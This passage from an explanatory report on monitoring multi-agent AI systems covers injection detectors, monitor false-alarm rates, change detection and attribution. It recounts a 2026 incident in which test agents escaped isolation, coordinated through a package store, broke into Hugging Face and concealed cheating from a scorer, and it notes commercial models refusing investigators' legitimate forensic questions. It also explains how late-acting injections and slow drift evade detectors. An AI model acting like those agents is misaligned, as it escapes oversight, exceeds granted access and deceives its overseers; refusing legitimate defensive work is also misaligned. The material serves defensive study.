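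The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five open models, in which the agents either searched a database or called services for weather, news and geography. The runs averaged 14 steps:

- 1,101 were clean runs with no fragments.
- 553 contained fragments, but the program failed to assemble or run.
- 428 were successful attacks.

They classed only the last group as unsafe, so an alarm on a run in the second group counts as a false alarm, even though the run was under attack.

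Their main detector is a conventional classifier that calculates statistics on the text, such as how random its characters look. It learned from complete runs, then scored new runs one step at a time and raised an alarm when the estimated probability of an attack exceeded a threshold:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Median first alarm | False alarms, clean runs | False alarms, failed attacks | False alarms, both |
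|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | Step 8 | 0.4% | 30.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | Step 9 | 0.2% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | Step 11 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

At the most permissive threshold, 0.5, the median alarm came six steps after the first fragment and five steps before the end of the run. The program is assembled only after the run, so an operator who can stop the run and withhold its memory from the assembler has time to prevent the attack.

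Fernandez Arias and colleagues then trained the same kind of detector on partial runs of every length. Its median first alarm came at the first step, with twelve steps remaining, but it rarely detected an attack in advance. Only 0.9% of the attacks it detected triggered an alarm before the first fragment arrived. In the earlier test, the median alarm was at step 8 and the median delay was six steps, so the first fragment typically arrives within the first few steps, often in the first. The original detector probably raised alarms later because it was trained on complete runs, and a partial run with one fragment looks different.

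Alerting earlier also led to false alarms on 1.1% of clean runs and 27.6% of all safe runs, which implies that the detector flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. Many operators would want to know about those attacks, so the 1.1% rate is the better guide to how often the detector would interrupt ordinary work.

A version of the detector that checked only the latest tool result also found nearly all the attacks within the first two steps, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% on clean runs, so combining evidence from several agents was unnecessary. A block of encrypted text is conspicuous in a weather report, even though no single fragment reveals what the program does.

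The detectors rely heavily on such surface features. A detector trained on the service-calling runs had an F1 of 0.000 on the database runs, because its threshold did not suit the ordinary text there. The researchers then replaced the encrypted fragments in the logs with ordinary English words that encode the same program. When they also removed text length from the detector's features, the median alarm was delayed to step 12, ten steps after the first fragment, and only 22.3% of the alarms came before the last fragment arrived. A small language model they fine-tuned on the rewritten runs did better, with a median alarm at step 2.

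Monitors designed to detect bad behaviour did poorly. One general-purpose language model classified almost every run as safe. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs and was right about only 25.9% of them. The agents' reasoning was normal throughout, as it is in the invoice case. But the invoice doesn't contain even a block of strange text, and the payment agent sends the money during the run, so there is no later assembly step to stop.

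### Which agent went wrong, and when?

Detection establishes that something is wrong with a run. Attribution identifies the agent and step responsible, so that someone can repair the system. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by asking what would have happened without the mistake. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, an error by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive when

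*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that step corrected) = 0

The later steps may change in response to the correction. If several errors meet the condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the invoice case, the payment would have gone to the right account if the intake agent had left out the unconfirmed number at step 3, the records agent had refused to save it at step 5, or the payment agent had held the payment at step 8. The definition selects step 3 if passing on the number counts as a mistake. But under the finance handbook, the records agent broke the rule at step 5. The agent that could have prevented a failure earliest may therefore not be the one that violated the policy.

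Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The failures are ordinary mistakes on research and web tasks, not attacks. Three experts labelled them by reading the logs, which took 23 to 31 hours each, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tried three ways of having a language model find the decisive step:

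- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One, which has longer logs and the only hand-designed team of agents in the collection, the best result for steps was 8.77%. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1, so current models may do considerably better.

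Later work tries to find mistakes during the run. According to Fernandez Arias and colleagues, AgentForesight tries to raise an alarm at the earliest decisive error using only the steps so far, and PrefixGuard learns from past logs to estimate the risk that a run will fail. Both learn from runs that failed their task, but an attack may succeed even when the agents complete the task. The comparison covers what the methods do but not how accurately they identify the step where the error occurred.

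DriftNet's results for injection points and AScope's for attack paths are much higher than the 14.2% on Who&When, but they aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. DriftNet's task is to find where the poison entered and AScope's is to find the path it took, while Who&When tests whether a method can find the mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

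## Why does a sensitive monitor either raise too many alarms or react late?

Suppose a large company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and attackers hijack 10 of them. The company's monitor detects 95% of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, which would be a good result in most of the tests described so far. Each day it raises about 1,000 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are real. At ten minutes per alert, the review takes about 168 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. The company can reduce alerts by making the monitor wait for stronger evidence, but the attackers can continue while it waits.

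### Rare attacks and false alarms

The share of alerts that are correct (the monitor's precision) depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of runs that attackers hijack, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate. Then:

precision = π*D* / ( π*D* + (1 − π)*F* )

With *D* at 95% and *F* at 1%, the same monitor gives these daily results:

| Hijacked runs per 100,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
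|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most runs in every row are legitimate. In the last row, perfect detection would add only one correct alert every two days. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 legitimate runs.

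Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about ordinary computer networks. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught both intrusions could flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless events if two thirds of its alarms were to be correct. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of the alarms would be correct, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring them well before then. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half its warnings are false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

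### Tests contain too many attacks

The figure of 10 hijacked runs a day is invented. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of a company's runs. But in the eleven evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

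Abbasi and colleagues calculated how their detectors would perform if 2% of runs were hijacked. One had an AUROC of 0.879, so it usually ranked an attack above a harmless run, but its precision would be only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct alert. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many harmless runs resembled attacks. A company whose agents often handle urgent payment requests would probably see precision near the lower end.

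They also tested AlignmentCheck, the LlamaFirewall component that looks for changes in an agent's goal. Running on an open Llama model, it would have a precision of 9.6% if 2% of runs were hijacked. Copty and colleagues had measured 95.9% in a test where nearly a quarter of the runs were successful attacks. The rarity of attacks explains only part of this gap, because with the error rates from the earlier test, precision at 2% would still be about 61%. The rest comes from differences between the tests, which used different models and rules for raising an alarm.

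When rogue runs are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. *StepShield* (2026) describes a language-model judge that detects 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, which the paper treats as realistic, about 60% of the judge's alerts are correct. If only 1 in 10,000 runs is rogue, about one alert in 590 would be correct. Detectors that scan text for planted instructions have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one such detector's alerts are correct when one text in ten contains an injection, but only 7.0% are correct when one in a thousand does.

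The false positive rate also differs between workplaces. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends measuring it on the agent's own tool outputs, because a detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose does not predict its rate on web pages or database results. The invoice company would need to run a candidate monitor on its own invoices before estimating how many reviewers to hire.

### Snowflake's review of its own alerts

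Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis software, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal use:

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed detections. At ten minutes per session, reviewing them all would have taken about 102 hours, or nearly five hours per confirmed case. Most of the authorised work involved activities that resemble an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting.

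These numbers are only indirect evidence about poisoned inputs, because Snowflake designed the detector mainly to find users who misuse agents, though some confirmed cases involved agents that went beyond what the user had asked. Snowflake also cautions that the figures do not measure accuracy in production. People reviewed only the sessions the detector selected, so the review cannot show how many cases the detector missed.

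A second check can reduce the load if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company passes its 1,000 daily alerts to a second monitor that has the same error rates but errs independently of the first. About 19 alerts would remain, nine of them correct, and a person could review them in just over three hours. In practice the errors will overlap, because a strange but legitimate document may set off both monitors. The second monitor helps most if it has information that the first lacks.

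In another account of its detector, Snowflake describes using a small model to screen every run and a stronger model to review the suspicious ones with information about the user's role and authority. In a trial with the company's security testers, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts after it took their authorisation into account. In a separate trial of about 12,000 runs by engineers, it flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace.

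Snowflake now processes about 18,000 runs a day this way and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which means at most 36 alerts and six hours of review a day. It does not publish how many of these alerts are correct or how many attacks the system misses. The second stage also needs a reliable record of who authorised what, which the invoice company lacks for changes of bank account.

### Collecting evidence over many runs

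Some attacks leave a sign in many runs that is too weak to justify an alarm in any single run. For the invoice company, the sign might be a payment to an account whose number changed in the past week. In a normal month, 2% of payment runs might show this sign because suppliers really did change banks. If attackers started sending false change-of-bank notices in the names of many suppliers, the share might rise to 6%. A monitor can detect that rise without identifying which payments are fraudulent.

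Statisticians call this problem change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's control chart sets limits around a process's normal values and raises an alarm when a new measurement falls outside them. It is easy to use but ignores earlier measurements, so it can take a long time to detect a small change.

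E. S. Page's cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the probability of an observation *x* under normal conditions and *f*₁(*x*) its probability after the change. After each new observation *x*ₙ, the score becomes

*W*ₙ = max( 0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log( *f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ) ) )

Here log is the natural logarithm. An observation that is more likely after the change raises the score, and one that is more likely under normal conditions lowers it, though never below zero. The method raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

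In the company's case, a run with the warning sign adds log(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10, to the score, while a run without it adds log(0.94/0.98), or about −0.04. Under normal conditions the score tends to fall back to zero. After the warning sign's rate rises to 6%, the score gains about 0.027 per run on average.

The manual for SigmaXL, a statistics program, compares a Shewhart chart with a CUSUM chart, which uses the running score. Both raise a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. When the average shifts by one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes about 44 measurements to raise an alarm, compared with about 10 for CUSUM.

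### How long the evidence takes

An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to set a higher threshold, and the score then takes longer to reach it. Let γ be the average number of runs between false alarms that the operator accepts, and *I* the average information that each run gives about the change. The delay is approximately

delay ≈ log γ / *I*

Halme and Koivunen explain that this is a lower limit for any method when γ is large. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible for large γ, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. Another algorithm therefore cannot do much better than CUSUM with the same observations.

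If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 runs, the calculation is:

*I* = 0.06 × log(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × log(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.02674

delay ≈ log(10,000) / 0.02674 ≈ 344 runs

At 100 runs a day, the monitor would raise the alarm after about 3.4 days. If all the extra account changes were fraudulent, about 14 payments would have gone to attackers by then.

The delay depends much more on the strength of the sign than on the accepted number of false alarms. This table gives it in runs:

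| Warning sign rises from 2% to | One false alarm per 1,000 runs | Per 10,000 runs | Per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,118 | 4,158 | 5,197 |
| 6% | 258 | 344 | 430 |
| 20% | 23 | 31 | 39 |

If the monitor is allowed ten times as many false alarms, it detects a rise to 6% only 86 runs sooner. Detecting a rise to 3% would take about six weeks at 100 runs a day, even with one false alarm per 10,000 runs. The company would gain more from a better warning sign, such as an account change with no phone call on record, because that should be much rarer among legitimate payments.

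The formula also assumes that the company knows both percentages and that the runs are independent. If the company has to guess how common the sign will be during an attack, detection will usually take longer. The method also can't detect a fraud that happens only once. Wednesday's payment would add 1.10 to the score, but the threshold for one false alarm per 10,000 runs is about 9.2.

Monitoring each agent separately adds to the delay. Suppose 100 agents each complete 100 runs a day, and each has its own CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,000 runs. Together they would raise about one false alarm a day. To reduce this to one every 100 days, the company would have to limit each CUSUM to one false alarm per million runs. Detecting the rise to 6% would then take 517 runs, or 5.2 days. Halme and Koivunen note that monitoring many data streams requires this kind of adjustment.

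*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies CUSUM to networks of agents and adjusts the threshold automatically to keep false alarms at a rate the designer chooses. The delay still grows with the threshold, so the method makes the trade-off easier to manage but does not remove it.

### Fixed and moving baselines

CUSUM and Shewhart charts both need a description of normal behaviour. Agents that learn from their work can make this description out of date. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the problem in a simulation. They measured the behaviour of a whole group of agents as follows:

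1. At each point in time, they put the same questions to every agent and converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. They compared all the agents' answers, including those of the same agent at different times, and placed the agents on a map where similar answers lie close together.
3. They compared the group's positions on the map at different times and gave each time a single number. Times when the group behaved similarly received similar numbers.
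4. They plotted these numbers on a Shewhart chart, with limits a set number of standard deviations from the average of a reference period.

The main simulation had five agents and 50 questions. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time, and the agents could learn most of the new answers only by asking one another. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, which was chance level. Agents that updated their memories did much better, so a useful monitor had to tolerate some memory changes.

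When Helm and colleagues used a chart with fixed limits set from an early period, it raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although there was no attacker. When they recalculated the limits from a moving window of recent behaviour, the group mostly stayed within them. But a moving baseline can hide an attacker's influence if the change is slow enough, because each small change becomes part of the baseline.

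If the payment agent gradually starts skipping the second check on large invoices, a chart with a fixed baseline could eventually flag the missing checks, but it would also flag legitimate changes, such as a new procedure for small invoices. A chart with a moving baseline might accept both the missing checks and the new procedure. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline moves, though Helm and colleagues suggest that running it alongside a Shewhart chart may make evasion harder.

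One conjecture is that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. The proof that slow attacks can escape detection covers only charts with a moving baseline, and it assumes that normal measurements are independent of one another, which was not true even in the simulation. The tested system also used later data to draw the map, so it would need changes before it could run live. It monitors the agents as a group and does not identify which one is responsible.

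A monitor that checks a firm rule, such as the finance handbook's required phone call, needs no baseline. For departures that no rule covers, the company could keep a fixed baseline and update it only after someone has reviewed the change, though this would take more staff time.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor could also avoid reacting late by estimating where a run is heading. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules use these to assign the run one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). For example, a run is elevated once the agent has accessed passwords, and violated if the agent then takes an irreversible action over the network.

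Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often runs moved from one level to another in 285 training runs. A run at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of becoming elevated. From the elevated level, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that a mild run reaches a violation within two steps is therefore about

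0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

The average risk within five steps is 46%, but it varies widely by type of task. From the mild level, the five-step risk is 85% for research and communication tasks, but below 5% for system administration and debugging. SafetyDrift uses a separate table for each type of task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and had a false positive rate of 38.2%. When the language model was also given the three most recent actions, it detected 57.9%, but its false positive rate rose to 47.1%.

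The warning would come early enough to stop many violations, but the false positive rate is far too high for the company with 100,000 runs a day. If 10 of those runs were hijacked, SafetyDrift would raise about 11,800 alerts, of which 9 or 10 would be correct. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,970 hours a day, the work of 246 full-time staff. The estimate is rough because the test included only 34 safe runs. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 5% to 27%, or about 5,000 to 27,000 false alarms a day.

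Violations were also common in this collection, occurring in 186 of the 357 runs, and they were concentrated in two of the four task types. All 100 research and communication runs had a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs. Flagging every run of these two types would have caught 97% of the violations with a false positive rate of 11.7%, almost the same as SafetyDrift's results. The task type may therefore account for much of SafetyDrift's success. In a company where most emails and reports are harmless, knowing the task type would help much less.

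SafetyDrift also rates risk by the type of tool and data, without checking the content. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that it may count an email as a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive details first. If the invoice company classed bank details as sensitive, every irreversible online payment to a supplier would count as a violation, whether or not the account number was genuine.

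## Why has detection taken days or weeks in practice?

In experiments, a monitor usually raises its alarm within a few steps or a few hundred runs. But in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test. Two weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's security tools had raised an alert about agents taking the same test. A more sensitive monitor would have shortened only part of the delay, because much of it came after that first warning.

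### From the poisoned input to the notice

Detection delay, counted from the first deviation to the alarm, covers only the middle of an incident. The attacker's text may wait before it has any effect, and after the alarm somebody still has to work out what happened, stop it and tell the people it harmed. In the invoice case, the stages might look like this (the dates after Wednesday's payment are invented too):

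| Stage | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Poison read | The intake agent reads the PDF | 1 (Monday) |
| First deviation | The records agent overwrites the account number | 1 |
| Evidence logged | The logs record the overwrite and then the payment | 1 and 3 |
| Alert | The supplier asks why nobody has paid | 31 |
| Recognition | A clerk phones the supplier and learns that the account is not the supplier's | 33 |
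| Attribution | An engineer traces the number to the records agent and the PDF | 36 |
| Containment | The company restores the old number and blocks payments to the false one | 36 |
| Notice | The company tells the supplier what happened | 37 |

The logs contained the false number and the payment by day 3, four weeks before anyone had a reason to look at them. A better monitor could have shortened those four weeks, but not the six days that followed. The company could also have frozen all payments on day 31, before looking for the cause.

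### How long planted text can wait

The time between reading and deviating is partly the attacker's choice. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, measure it in turns of the agent's run. If the poison becomes readable at turn *t*ᵢₙⱼ and the agent first serves the attacker at turn *t*_dev, the latency is

Λ = *t*_dev − *t*ᵢₙⱼ

To compare runs of different lengths, they divide Λ by the number of turns in the attacked run or in a clean run of the same task, whichever is longer, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent reads the poison at turn 2 and deviates at turn 6, so Λ is 4. If the clean run has 8 turns and the attacked run has 10, the normalised latency is 4/10, or 0.4.

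Strictly speaking, this measures when the agent acts, though Yang and colleagues describe it as how long a defender stays unaware of the attack. A monitor might detect the poisoning earlier, or miss the action altogether.

An agent does no damage while the text waits, but a late attack can be harder to stop. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that each one looked like part of a normal workflow and left several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. The attacker's goal, the tool and the position of the poison stayed the same. They then tried both versions against two trained detectors, PIGuard and TSGuard, and against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections:

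| Defence | Original attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| TSGuard | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |

The rewritten attacks were both later and more plausible, so the comparison can't show how much the delay itself contributed. Some further evidence comes from a second test, on 132 late-acting attacks, where the share that got past PIGuard rose from 26.3% to 42.1% as the latency grew.

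CoDeL is a training method built on this measure. An attacking program searches for planted texts that succeed and take effect late, the agent trains on the ones that beat it, and the search starts again against the improved agent. When the agent was not retrained, the search raised the attack success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%. The rate levelled off near 51% when the search rewarded success alone. Training against the late-acting attacks cut the success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2% for one small model, compared with 7.0% when the search ignored latency.

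Both models in the study were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues expect larger models to detect a delayed deviation sooner, but they also think that models which follow instructions better may be more susceptible to a plausible instruction.

### When the text waits in memory

In these tests, the wait ends when the run ends, but it can continue past that point if the agent has memory. The false account number has no effect until an invoice from that supplier falls due, which took two days in the example but could take three months with a supplier that bills quarterly.

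Measuring latency in turns hides the calendar delay. If the count starts when the payment agent reads the supplier's record at step 7, the latency is one turn, however long the number has been there. To measure the calendar delay, a monitor needs data on when the number entered the record and which document it came from. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and pays the supplier quarterly, investigators would have the hijacked payment but no record of the PDF that supplied the number.

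Few public records of attacks through poisoned inputs show both when an agent read the input and when the alarm was raised. Forcepoint and Google found planted instructions on the open web, but the date of discovery isn't enough to calculate a detection delay without also knowing when an agent read the instructions and acted on them. Delays of weeks or months are therefore inferred from how agent memory works more than they are measured from actual attacks.

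### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented long delay was in an OpenAI incident that did not begin with a poisoned input. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with agents it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. The agents left messages for each other in an internal store for software packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for help cheating on the test.

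In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes this to impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that turned other agents away from their goals. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The messages worked somewhat like poisoned inputs, but other OpenAI agents wrote them, and no outsider planted anything. The case is therefore evidence about what happens after a first deviation, but not about how long an attacker's text stays dormant.

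The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's report, are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first message to other agents |
| 26 May | Agents get unauthorised internet access through the package store, and around this time a team at OpenAI notices some of this behaviour |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
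| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and staff take the package store offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing whose agents were responsible |
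| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. Attribution came nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face, 12 days after the agents regained internet access, 23 days after the first alert, and 69 days after the first message. The earliest messages came from other training runs, so the 69 days do not measure one continuous attack. But the model that did most of the damage had access to an earlier message board while OpenAI was training it.

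An outside investigation supports part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the agents' messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had investigated or responded, so the dates of the internal alerts come mainly from OpenAI's own report.

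### Alerts that did not stop the test

On 27 June, most of the early stages went quickly. The tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to OpenAI's own agents, which were using the package store as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI had judged the behaviour less serious than it was.

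The agents' activity overloaded the package store on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline that day, withdrew the credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not understand the messages between agents. The 27 June responders had already identified the board, so their finding seems not to have reached the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

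Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but later agents found other routes. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the whole series of tests closed until someone understood why the agents were cooperating.

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, though an alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. OpenAI had also already studied the incident closely when it made this claim, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor.

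Hugging Face had a similar problem on a shorter scale. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), but nobody combined them in time and the alerts were given too low a priority. The break-in began on a Saturday, and the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running commands on one machine. The last recorded action came on Monday, about 58 hours after the first data left the production systems, when the security team had already cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

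### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and could describe much of it by 16 July, but it did not know which model had powered the agents or who ran them. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and, according to OpenAI, did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

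Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its responsibility through this routine request. If its agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on the 19th, and attribution might have taken longer.

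The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report published before OpenAI's own, gives a broadly similar sequence. Its sources said that OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face's notice, when staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Reuters could not establish why staff were searching the logs, but OpenAI's report attributes the search to the alert. Reuters dates the companies' first communication about the hack to around 20 July, whereas OpenAI dates its first contact as a customer to 17 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked.

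Other organisations also had parts of the record. The agents had used a code sandbox that ran on a third company's service. Hugging Face said it reconstructed the attack from the sandbox's logs, which it then matched with logs from its own platform (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Evidence of the invoice fraud would be split in much the same way. The company has the PDF and the agents' logs, the supplier knows no money arrived, and the attacker's bank knows who owns the account.

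### Too many records to read

Once the companies knew what to look for, the amount of data slowed them down. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from 11 July. The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators could read the rest after they worked out the encryption.

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards classified the investigators' questions about the attack as attempts to carry one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

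Wijk and colleagues had a larger collection of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in free model credits, but still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Some of the records were also false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small misstatements about what the agent had done, because the agents had tried to hide their cheating from an automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors receive, so the two findings may concern different records. An investigator who had only the altered transcripts could still draw the wrong conclusion about an agent.

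The volume of data better explains why it took so long to reconstruct what happened than why the response came late. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often runs several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. But the alerts of 27 June and 5 July flagged the relevant activity, and staff could have decided whether to stop a test without reading 70,000 messages.

### Valid credentials

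Agents that use genuine credentials can be hard to tell apart from the people or programs those credentials belong to. Before the break-in, agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code on Hugging Face's systems, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials.

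Shared credentials also make it harder to attribute actions. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package store, so the credential alone could not identify which workload was behind a log entry. The three agents in the invoice case would be equally hard to tell apart if they all used one database account.

A monitor can still detect unusual use of a valid credential, which is roughly what happened on 19 July. This works less well when the use is ordinary, as it was when the records agent updated the supplier's record on Monday.

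### After the final alert

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. That delay would be respectable for human investigators, but it gave the agents time to greatly expand their access. In those hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores of passwords and keys, and one of them created a new administrator account.

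Full containment took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

Material left by earlier agents made containment harder. Stopping those agents had not removed the keys their attack left in shared storage. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found the keys and used them to regain administrator access. A company would have the same problem if it halted its payment agent but left the false account number in memory.

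The companies notified the public comparatively quickly. Hugging Face published its notice three days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI disclosed its role one day after they connected their investigations.

### A survey of companies

Delays of several hours may be common, though the evidence is weak. In Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, published in April 2026, 58% of organisations said detecting and responding to incidents takes five hours or longer. In the same survey, 47% had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent, and 53% said agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their intended permissions.

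Zenity, which commissioned the survey, sells detection and response tools for AI agents, so it benefits if long delays appear widespread. The 58% figure combines detection with response and covers any time of five hours or more, so it would include both OpenAI's five and a half hours on 19 July and a delay of several months. The survey covers agent security in general, so the figure does not show how long companies take to find poisoned inputs. If both percentages refer to the same organisations, at least 11% gave a time of five hours or more without having reported an incident, which suggests that some respondents were estimating how long they would take.

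The answers about ownership may be more informative, because a company can check them against a list of its agents. Only 15% of organisations said more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34%, was that between 26% and 50% did. When an agent has no owner, its alerts may reach a security team that doesn't know what the agent is supposed to do. The team then has to find someone who does before it can decide whether to stop the run.

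## What must a governance layer check while several agents run?

OpenAI's security tools raised alerts about its agents, but the agents kept running while staff worked out what the alerts meant. A policy engine uses written rules to allow, block or hold an action before it happens. In a group of agents, it can't evaluate an action by looking only at the agent taking it, because on Wednesday the payment agent in the invoice case does only what it does every week.

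### Between the proposal and the action

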